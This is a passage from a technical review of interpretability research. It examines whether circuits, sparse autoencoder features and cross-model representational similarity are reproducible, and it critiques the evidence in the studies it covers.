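Two circuits agree on a prompt if both get it right or both get it wrong. If each is right on 90% of prompts and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of prompts. An observed agreement of 82% would then give κ = 0, because κ measures agreement beyond chance. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but κ was only 0.015, so knowing which prompts one circuit got wrong barely helped predict which ones another got wrong.

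This is weaker evidence of different mechanisms than it seems. A third of the analyses produced circuits with only 10 edges, and the smallest circuits were right on only about half of the prompts. Circuits with near-chance accuracy will make unrelated mistakes whatever they have in common. Larger circuits were right on up to 95% of prompts, so κ depended on the few they got wrong. Different replacement values could easily change which borderline prompts a circuit got wrong, even if the underlying mechanism were the same.

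Bayat Makou and colleagues also compared circuits prompt by prompt. In the four larger models, the circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts. But those circuits had average accuracies of 88% to 96%, and two circuits that accurate would agree on about 79% to 92% of prompts even if their mistakes were unrelated. The raw agreement in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* is therefore compatible with a κ as low as Mahale's, so the two studies may not conflict on this point.

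The case for a single computation has to rest on the transfer tests, which compare average accuracy on different kinds of input. These tests are better at detecting a circuit that works for one kind and fails for another than at distinguishing two mechanisms that both work for every kind. The researchers also copied the residual stream at the final token from one band's run into another's, and in the four larger models the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time. But that figure comes from the layer where copying worked best, usually near the end of the model. By then the stream probably already contains the answer, so copying it would work even if the model had computed the answer differently for each band.

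Both studies could be right, because they varied different things. Running one method on different inputs may give interchangeable circuits, while Miller and colleagues showed that changing the replacement value changes the job the circuit has to do. One could test this explanation by selecting only the Mahale circuits that recover most of the model's accuracy, grouping them by size and replacement method, and applying Bayat Makou's transfer test. If the edges common to most analyses in a group were enough to do the task, the differences between that group's circuits would be mostly superficial. If circuits worked within their own group but failed under another group's replacement method, the analysts would have answered different questions. If circuits failed even within their own group, different settings would be picking out different computations. Calculating κ for both sets of circuits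 and running both studies on the same task would also help.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

Exhaustive testing is possible in a language model if the researcher first narrows the search to a few parts. The company Goodfire had reported that removing a group of 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons such a change requires and whether other neurons could produce it too. Yavuz selected 12 neurons at a time and tested all 4,096 subsets of each selection.

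The questions took two steps to answer. For example, to answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" with "Scar", a model has to identify the main character as Simba. Yavuz also asked the model "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" and copied the activations of the 12 neurons from that run into the run on the full question. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", on most questions, while copying the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

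| Model | Questions on which copying all 12 neurons flips the answer | Of these, questions with two non-overlapping subsets that each flip it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

So a sentence like "these neurons make the model answer Scar" can be true of two groups that have no neuron in common. Non-overlapping subsets were more common when the model was less confident, as measured by the margin between its scores for the right and intermediate answers. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, and for 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz calls this result exploratory because the cut-off of 4 came from looking at the data.

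Simple addition could explain much of this pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2.4, any five neurons can flip the answer, so there are many pairs of subsets with no neurons in common. If the margin is 4, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine share at least six. The real effects were roughly additive, although subsets usually had somewhat less effect than the sum of their neurons' separate effects. Two non-overlapping subsets may therefore be parts of one pool of small contributions rather than two mechanisms that are each sufficient. The search also covered only the 12 selected neurons, so it could easily miss alternatives elsewhere in the model.

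In another experiment, two replacement methods gave opposite results for the same neurons. Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons had a similar effect on new questions. By the usual standards, this is good evidence that the neurons help the model recall capitals.

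But replacing the neurons' activations with their values from other questions about capitals changed almost nothing. The activations barely varied between questions, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. The model seems to depend on these neurons being on, but there was no sign that they carry information about any particular city. A comparison with random neurons can't reveal this, since the selected neurons do matter more than random ones. Testing whether a group of neurons carries anything specific to the question requires substituting values from other questions.

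### Does the network do the task twice?

Some of the disagreement between circuits comes from redundancy in the model itself. When Wang and colleagues disabled the attention heads that normally supply the right name in GPT-2, other heads that had been mostly inactive took over. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found similar self-repair and called it the hydra effect. Removing a component may therefore have little effect even if the model normally relies on it.

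Redundancy also makes search results arbitrary, because ACDC deletes whichever of two adequate routes it tests first. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, changed only the order in which ACDC tested the attention heads within each layer of GPT-2. The resulting circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them. Edge attribution patching also selected different edges when the researchers changed only the names in the prompts, which should not affect how the model solves the task.

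Such differences could come from real alternative routes, or from edges that hardly matter and happen to fall just above or below the threshold. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* contains some evidence for the second explanation. ACDC had selected some edges for only one band, and a second scoring method ranked most of these too low to keep. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that their results directly support the claims that the search is unstable and that several adequate circuits exist. They consider it unproven that the model itself has several independent pathways, because nobody had tested this by removing whole circuits, separately and together.

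After finding one circuit for indirect object identification, Chen and colleagues looked for alternatives by penalising the search for reusing its edges. This produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that shared only 96. Each answered every test prompt correctly when the researchers set all other edges to zero. They conclude that several mechanisms for the task coexist in the model and are active in normal operation, unlike the backup heads.

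Their own figures give some reason to doubt that the two circuits are independent. When they removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. Either both circuits need the 96 edges they share, or the second circuit works only when most of the network is set to zero. As with the dormant pathways, setting everything else to zero shows what a set of edges can do, but not what the model ordinarily does with them.

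The circuits also share more structure than their small overlap suggests. Chen and colleagues repeated the penalised search to obtain 20 circuits, and found 11 edges common to all of them. A circuit of only those 11 edges gave the right answer on more than 90% of prompts, and a circuit of only three edges did so on 86.7%. When the researchers excluded these three edges from the search, they found no circuit that did the whole task well. They did find good circuits without them when they searched separately on prompts where the name to predict comes first and prompts where it comes second. Whether the three edges are essential therefore depends on whether the two kinds of prompt count as one task or two.

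The clearest evidence of redundancy in the network itself comes from removing these three edges while leaving the rest of the model intact. They form a chain from the input, through the first perceptron block and an attention head in the eleventh layer, to the output. Removing any one of them should break the chain, but accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher, so a researcher who tested the edges one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. Removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%, which means the model usually preferred the wrong name.

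## Sparse dictionaries retrained on the same activations

A network's architecture defines its attention heads, perceptron blocks and neurons, so two researchers who disagree about a circuit can at least agree on the list of possible parts. But sparse dictionary features come from training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the model's activations, and training the SAE again may produce a different list.

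### How an SAE learns its features

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a list f of strengths, one for each feature, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from them:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a feature's direction, normally scaled to length 1. The corresponding row of W_enc determines which activations switch the feature on. The function σ is often ReLU, so no strength is negative. Training adjusts both halves to minimise

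‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f).

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(f) is a penalty for using many features, usually the sum of the strengths. The researcher chooses λ to set how much sparsity matters. A popular alternative, the TopK SAE, has no such penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths for each activation. The researcher also chooses the number of features (the dictionary size), which is usually many times the number of dimensions in x.

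Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Because the loss has many local minima, two seeds can lead to different dictionaries even when everything else is the same.

### Features shared by two runs

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much the seed matters. Features have no natural order, so they first had to pair up the features of two SAEs. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the decoder directions and once for the encoder rows. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees, which sounds lenient, but two random directions in 768 dimensions are almost never less than 80 degrees apart.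 (Like any cosine, it depends on the choice of inner product.)

Two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, each with about 33,000 features, shared 42% of their features, although both saw the same text in the same order. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Larger dictionaries and more active features lowered the overlap, and longer training raised it. ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, which may partly explain why earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries found over 90% agreement.

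Adding more runs reduces the share of unmatched features only slowly. When nine dictionaries were trained from different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical Pythia dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Features that appeared in more runs were easier to describe on average, but some unmatched features were also easy to understand. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the feature paired with it in another run pointed in an almost unrelated direction.

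Paulo and Belrose mention the hope of listing all of a model's features and then checking, for example, that it will never lie. A list from one run leaves out intelligible features, and the trend over nine seeds suggests that a few more runs would not complete the list.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) used SAEs of different sizes to test whether a large enough dictionary contains the model's true features. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its members don't break down into smaller ones.

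A method called stitching tests whether an SAE is complete by adding features to it from a larger SAE. If the smaller SAE's reconstruction error falls, the added feature carries information that the SAE lacked. If the error rises, the SAE is now representing the same thing twice. In GPT-2 small, a dictionary of 1,536 features had 657 without a close counterpart in a dictionary of 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding such features tended to reduce the error, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. The same happened at each step up to 12,288 features.

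The sparsity penalty causes a different problem in larger dictionaries. Suppose a network represents "blue" and "square" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and the penalty is the sum of the feature strengths. Rebuilding a blue square from these two features gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while a single "blue square" feature of length 1, pointing halfway between them, gives a penalty of only √2 ≈ 1.41. With three colours and three shapes, a large SAE can lower its penalty by learning nine compounds instead of six basic features, whether or not these compounds have any special role in the network.

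Leask and colleagues looked for such compounds by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of the first. It broke 49,152 directions into combinations of 2,304 simpler ones, using about four for each. The parts of the Albert Einstein feature included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

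Many features of large dictionaries are therefore not atomic, but this doesn't show that their parts are. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the original directions, which leaves a good deal of the Einstein feature outside its parts. Being able to split a direction also doesn't mean that GPT-2 assembles it from those parts. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing a dictionary size that suits the task.

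### Three directions on a circle

Two dictionaries can have no features in common and still describe the same structure. Suppose a model's activations lie on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE has three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. Every point on the circle lies on one of these directions or between two neighbouring ones, so the SAE can rebuild it exactly with at most two active features. If we rotate all three directions by 60 degrees, none of them matches an original direction, but the SAE can still rebuild every point in the same way.

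| Point on the circle | Features at 0°, 120° and 240° | Features at 60°, 180° and 300° |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 × (0°) | 1 × (300°) + 1 × (60°) |
| 30° | 1.15 × (0°) + 0.58 × (120°) | 0.58 × (300°) + 1.15 × (60°) |
| 60° | 1 × (0°) + 1 × (120°) | 1 × (60°) |

If the points are spread evenly, both dictionaries have the same average penalty and no reconstruction error, so the training loss can't favour either. Yet the nearest directions in the two dictionaries are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, and the matching rule would report that they share nothing. Only the plane is common to both. (Some later studies ignore the sign of the cosine. They would count all three features as shared, because the second dictionary is the first with every direction reversed.)

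Something similar may happen in language models. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on the same GPT-2 activations. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a feature whose decoder direction matched it with a cosine of at least 0.7. On average, about 75% did, a higher share than in the earlier work, which used larger dictionaries and also compared the encoder rows. About half of the features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the runs), and about a tenth were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%).

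Deleting the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions much more than deleting unstable ones, even when the researchers deleted four times as many unstable features to compensate for their being active less often. Unstable features tended to respond to surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation. These results make the disagreement between runs less alarming, at least for ordinary text. But the test measured average effects, and deleting a feature that matters only in rare situations, as one for deception might, would hardly change the average.

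Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the directions that best summarised one SAE's unstable features summarised another's almost as well. They then built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. New SAEs found the other 80 features almost every time, but a feature in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. As on the circle, the SAEs could find the same plane but learn different directions within it.

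In GPT-2, the shared region is much larger than a plane. The unstable features filled about 60% of the available space, by a measure of effective dimension, and the stable ones filled about 80%. Some of this gap could be because there are five times as many stable features. A region this large restricts the features much less than a plane would. Gerasimov and colleagues also say their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises in this way.

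### Removing a feature and its match

Even if two runs share a subspace, editing the model with their features can give different results. In the circle example, the point at 60° is the sum of the directions at 0° and 120° in the first dictionary, so removing the feature at 0° moves the point to 120°. In the second dictionary, the same point has only one active feature, and removing it leaves the zero vector.

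A close match in direction doesn't guarantee the same effect either, because two features can point the same way but be active on different inputs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature, separately removed the matching feature found in another run, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

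| Model and layer | Matched pairs that passed | Passed, among pairs with both cosines above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 of 2,560 (12%) | 304 of 512 (59%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 of 2,560 (41%) | 1,057 of 1,338 (79%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 1,790 of 2,560 (70%) | 1,790 of 2,016 (89%) |

The usual threshold of 0.7 accepts many pairs with different effects, though no pair below it passed. When Li replaced one of the SAEs with a control whose feature directions stayed random, no pair passed, so the matches that do pass are unlikely to be accidents.

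Li tested whether features without a good match had been split among several features in the other run, by fitting a weighted sum of all the other SAE's features to each unmatched one. At most 33 of the 3,814 pairs with poor matches passed with this substitute. These were image models, and language models may behave differently. But the result fits the circle, where no fixed mixture of one dictionary's features reproduces the effect of removing a feature from the other.

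### When theory guarantees a unique dictionary

Mathematicians studied sparse dictionaries long before anyone applied them to language models. They usually assume that a true dictionary D* generated the data, so that each data point x equals D*z* plus noise, where most entries of z* are zero. They then ask when the data are enough to recover D* and z*.

Even when the dictionary is known, an activation may not determine the strengths of its features. With directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the activation (2, 1) can be written as either 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) or 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1). The *spark* of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, which is 3 here. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that a combination of m features is unique if the spark is greater than 2m. The proof subtracts one combination from another,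 as Hu and colleagues did for their condition.

This condition is easy to meet in theory. In 768 dimensions, directions chosen at random almost certainly have a spark of 769, so any exact combination of up to 384 features is unique. But SAEs only reconstruct activations approximately. The TopK SAEs that Gerasimov's team trained left about 11% of the variance unexplained, and several different combinations may reconstruct an activation within that much error.

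A guarantee that tolerates error needs a stronger condition, such as the restricted isometry property:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖² for every sufficiently sparse z.

In other words, any small group of features must be nearly perpendicular. Because nobody can check every group in a large dictionary, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) requires this only for groups that arise from pairs of real inputs. It proves that if the data are varied enough, two SAEs that meet this condition and have low reconstruction error will nearly agree on features and strengths, apart from order and sign.

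To be "varied enough", the inputs must include, for every feature, pairs that share that feature and no other. Suppose one feature stands for the word "lion" and another for words starting with L. Any two inputs that share the first also share the second, so the requirement fails. Many human concepts form such hierarchies, and an SAE can merge the general feature into the specific one, so that the feature for L stays off when the word is "lion".

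*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) cites another guarantee, by Cui and colleagues, for extremely sparse features whose directions have dot products of zero or less. If this applies to every pair, there can be at most two features per dimension, or 1,536 in a space of 768 dimensions, far fewer than SAEs are usually trained to find. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows more features than dimensions and doesn't require their number to be known, but it identifies the smallest set that fits. In the example of coloured shapes, that would favour the six basic features, while an SAE's sparsity penalty favours the nine compounds.

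The conditions are coherent but seem implausible for unmodified language models. Barez and colleagues similarly call strongly overlapping features "likely unavoidable" in these models. They see more promise in fine-tuning the language model together with its SAE while forcing the feature directions to be perpendicular. This makes the features easier to identify, but it changes the network, so the resulting dictionary describes the changed network rather than the original.

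### Training for agreement

Researchers can also improve the SAE without changing the language model. Nelson and colleagues modified the TopK design to allow negative strengths, penalise groups of features that were far from perpendicular, and use a more powerful encoder. With all three changes, the SAE was almost perfectly reproducible on artificial data with random feature directions, but the results on Pythia-160M were mixed.

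| SAE for Pythia-160M | Average cosine of matched features | Active features shared by two runs, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| standard TopK | 0.81 | about 23 |
| with negative strengths | 0.87 | about 31 |
| also with the penalty | 0.86 | about 28 |
| also with the stronger encoder | 0.80 | about 22 |

The last version reconstructed activations best, but its dictionaries agreed least across training runs. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem is optimisation. They also prove that two SAEs can have identical dictionaries and still assign different features to the same input, so comparing directions alone can overstate agreement.

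Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights. On a small Pythia model, the share of features that recurred across runs rose from under 2% to about 35%. But these percentages count only live features, and the penalty left about 90% of the dictionary dead. The number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from a more suitable dictionary size, but they did not compare their autoencoders with ordinary ones that had small dictionaries from the start.

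Agreement often has a price in reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of SAE on GPT-2 at similar sparsity:

| Type of SAE | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Even after 10 billion tokens of training, about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable. A more successful method was to pool features from many runs, start a new SAE from the ones that recurred most often, and train it briefly. This SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. However, choosing features because they recur guarantees much of the agreement between runs.

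### Transformers with random weights

An SAE can find intelligible features in an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature from examples of text that activated it, and the researchers scored each description by how well it predicted the feature's activity on other text. In the larger models, trained and random networks had similar scores. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

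One possible explanation is that text is already sparse, since most words and topics are absent from any given sentence. If the input to a layer is x = Dz with a sparse z, multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same sparse strengths z and new directions WD. This happens even if the network has learned nothing. Random networks may even make their inputs sparser, and Heap and colleagues found some evidence for both effects in toy models.

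They don't conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained networks. In the random networks, features mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, whereas in the trained ones they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The scores didn't reflect this difference. Earlier work had also found a clear gap between trained and random networks, both in one-layer models and in models that play chess.

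Gerasimov and colleagues offer a partial reply. When they trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the proportion of stable features collapsed, although many features still had convincing descriptions. Testing reproducibility therefore revealed something that the descriptions did not. The comparison covers only one model, and the result is a little puzzling if random networks pass on the sparse structure of text, because one would expect different training runs to find that structure too.

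### Is a reproducible dictionary the network's own?

Nelson and colleagues call reproducibility a "bare minimum" and argue that two runs giving different accounts of a model's true mechanism can't both be correct. This is right if the network has one true list of features. In the circle example, though, both dictionaries describe every point correctly, and the mistake is to treat either set of three directions as the network's basic units. Disagreement between runs may then be a useful sign that the researcher should look for a plane.

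Agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the method can produce it. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, normally gives the same answer every time, but this doesn't show that a network uses those directions as units. The sparsity penalty could likewise lead every run to the same nine coloured shapes. Starting from the same seed can also produce agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, and they think this probably explains another team's success in matching features between neighbouring layers.

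A stronger test would vary the dictionary size, sparsity rule and training text as well as the seed, and then check whether removing the surviving features has the same effect on the model. The experiment on image models did part of this. Out of 640 features in each setting, between 50 and 368 had, in each of the four other runs, a match whose removal changed the output in nearly the same way. That is good evidence that these features don't depend on the seed. But within each setting, all five SAEs had the same size and sparsity penalty, so they could still all have learned the same compounds that another dictionary would split.

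## Whether different models converge on the same representation

Two dictionaries trained on one network may agree only because the same sparsity penalty shaped both. Agreement between different networks looks like better evidence. If models with different designs and training data all divided their inputs in the same way, the division would probably come from the world, or from the task of predicting it, rather than from the researcher. Such agreement would be a good reason to prefer one set of features to its rivals.

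### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Much of the argument's appeal comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when trained on different kinds of data.

To test this, they compared how models arrange the same inputs. For 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images, they found each image's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model's activations and each caption's ten nearest in a language model's. The score, mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. A photo of a lighthouse scores 0.3 if three of its ten nearest images have captions among the ten nearest to its own caption.

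Huh and colleagues found that language models that predicted text better had more overlap with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks were also more alike. But the overlap between vision and language models reached only 0.16, which means they shared between one and two of an input's ten nearest neighbours on average. Chance would give about 0.01. The researchers leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and aиperfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

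Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and deep networks favour simple solutions. The first fits Méloux and colleagues' finding that training a small network on several Boolean functions reduced the number of valid explanations. Huh and colleagues also prove that certain idealised learners end up with the same dot products between their representations of inputs, whether they learn from images or text. The proof assumes that each kind of data encodes the same events without losing information, which isn't true of captions.

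### Correcting for chance

Another common measure is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, it subtracts the average activation and makes a table of the dot products between the activations for every pair of inputs. It then takes the cosine between the two models' tables. Huh and colleagues found only a weak upward trend with this measure.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that large models can get high similarity scores by chance. One reason is width. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the chance level of linear CKA, which grows with the number of directions in which activations vary. With 1,024 inputs, it is about 0.10 if both models' activations vary equally in 100 directions, and about 0.39 if they vary equally in 400. Depth also raises chance scores, because researchers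 usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. The number of comparisons rises from 144 for two 12-layer models to 1,600 for two 40-layer models.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by finding out what the same procedure yields when the pairing is meaningless:

1. Score every pair of layers on the real image–caption pairs, and keep the highest score, T.
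2. Shuffle the captions so that images get the wrong ones, using the same shuffle at every layer, and again keep the highest score.
3. Repeat the shuffle a few hundred times, and set a threshold τ at the 95th percentile of all these scores, including T.
4. Report (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if T is below τ.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and they saw no systematic increase in CKA with model size. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The models' representations were similar in which inputs were close together, but not in how close they were. They therefore propose a weaker Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, under which networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

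Calibration can also introduce a trend. Suppose a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large one scores 0.45 with a threshold of 0.35. The calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.15, so the order reverses. The reversal would be right if the large model's extra similarity were due to chance. But Shi and colleagues found that the threshold is set by the pair of layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the highest real score. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and size from 0.68 to −0.85, though the test included only three sizes. When they fixed the layers in advance, the trend kept its original direction in all four families studied, so they consider global convergence an open question.

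Smaller choices also affect the result. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activation values before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues skipped that step for another family, BLOOMZ, the trend at the middle layers changed from upward to downward on both nearest-neighbour overlap and CKA.

### Neighbours, distances and density

Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and records only which inputs are neighbours, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) separates these two differences with a two-by-two design. Its global counterpart to neighbour overlap uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. The score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees. The paper also introduces stricter versions of both overlap measures,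 in which a shared link counts for less if its length differs between the two models.

One study compared 12 language models with 17 vision models. After calibration, all 204 pairs were significantly similar on both measures that ignore distance, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968. Requiring similar distances lowered the local and global scores by nearly the same amount.

| Strictness | Weight of a link whose length differs by 10% | Local score that remains | Global score that remains |
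|---|---|---|---|
| mild | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| moderate | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| strict | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The table alone is weak evidence, because scores have to fall when the test gets harder. The increase with model capability also flattened, which is stronger evidence. You et al. conclude that models converge at both scales on which inputs are related, but much less on the distances between them.

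The evidence for the global half of that conclusion is weaker than it appears. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links the models shared. The supposedly global score therefore mostly measures local agreement. The remaining links matched more often than chance would predict, but there is no established trend with model size.

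Even the agreement on neighbours is coarse. With only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, searched for neighbours among up to 15 million images and captions, and the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a larger collection, a vision model might find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. The overlap stayed stable when they let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, so the models share broad categories. Identifying individual features requires agreement on much finer distinctions.

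### What a similarity score leaves open

Even if two models had a perfect similarity score, we couldn't tell which directions are their features. For example, two models might represent coloured shapes in two dimensions, with the second model's activations being the first's rotated by 45 degrees.

| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| blue square | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| blue circle | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
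| red square | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) |
| red circle | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |

In Model A, the first coordinate gives the colour and the second gives the shape. In Model B, the first coordinate separates blue circles from red squares, and the second separates blue squares from red circles. But the dot products are the same. A blue square's product with itself is 2, with a blue circle 0, and with a red circle −2 in both models. Linear CKA is therefore exactly 1. In general, if X holds one model's activations as rows and R is a rotation, then

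(XR)(XR)ᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ,

so no score computed from dot products can favour one set of axes. Huh and colleagues' idealised proof has the same limit, since it determines only the dot products.

The measures differ in which other transformations leave their scores unchanged. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) discusses a family of measures based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the most correlated linear combinations of two models' activations. These measures' scores stay the same under any invertible linear map of the activations.

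| Measure | Rotation | Uneven stretching | Changing distances but not their order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | same score | same score | can change |
| linear CKA | same score | can change | can change |
| nearest-neighbour overlap | same score | can change | same score |
| spanning-tree overlap | same score | can change | same score |

A high score is still informative. Model B also has a direction for colour, along its diagonal, so a linear classifier can read colour from either model. But the score is not evidence that colour and shape are the basic features and "blue square" a compound, or the reverse. A layer's design may single out its neurons as coordinates, but that evidence comes from the architecture, and a researcher would have it even with only one model to study.

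### Matching features across models

Comparing dictionary features one by one could in principle favour one basis over others. Researchers usually pair features that are active on the same tokens, because two models' feature directions lie in different spaces and can't be compared directly by cosine.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ran two models on the same text and paired each sparse autoencoder feature in one with the feature in the other whose activity correlated with it most. They then tested whether features close together in one model had partners close together in the other. They report high similarity between the models' middle layers compared with random pairings. Their main comparisons were between models in the same family, such as Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B with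 Gemma-2-9B.

This result describes features that have a good partner and doesn't show how many do. Lan and colleagues first removed pairs that responded mostly to punctuation or padding, pairs whose most activating tokens had no keyword in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. They say they don't measure whether the features are the models' true ones. They hypothesize that the dictionaries have similar arrangements even if the features themselves differ, and their measures of arrangement don't change under rotation.

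*Towards Universality* (2024) compares less similar models, a Pythia transformer and Mamba, a language model with a different architecture. For each of the 24,576 features in a Pythia dictionary, it finds the highest correlation with any feature in a Mamba dictionary over a million tokens. A match can't be due to the transformer design, since Mamba doesn't share it, but it could still be due to the text both models were given. Heap and colleagues found that features in networks with random weights mostly respond to particular tokens, so a feature for the token "lion" would probably have a match in almost any other network, trained or not.

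The autoencoders could also cause a match, since the same sparsity penalty may give both dictionaries a "blue square" feature. A missing match is also ambiguous, because Paulo and Belrose found that even two dictionaries for the same model can differ in most of their features.

Newer methods avoid the matching step. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) mentions crosscoders, which tie several dictionaries together during training, and *SharedSAE* (2026) proposes one dictionary for several language models. These methods produce a common list of features by design, so the list isn't evidence of convergence. It would be better evidence if the shared dictionary performed as well as one trained on each model alone, both at reconstructing that model's activations and at predicting the effects of removing features.

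### Must good models be alike?

Under the conditions described earlier, models with identical predictions have final layers that differ only by a linear map. Nielsen and colleagues prove that this need not be even roughly true of models whose predictions are only similar, so good performance does not guarantee convergence.

A simplified version of their construction has four labels and two-dimensional activations. In the first model, the output vectors for cat, dog, truck and ship point east, north, west and south. In the second, dog and truck trade places. Each image's activation has length 1 and points the same way as the vector for its correct label. If the output vectors have length 10, both models give the correct label a probability of 99.99%, so their predictions are almost identical. But cats are opposite trucks in the first model and opposite dogs in the second. No linear map turns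 one arrangement into the other, because linear maps keep opposite points opposite.

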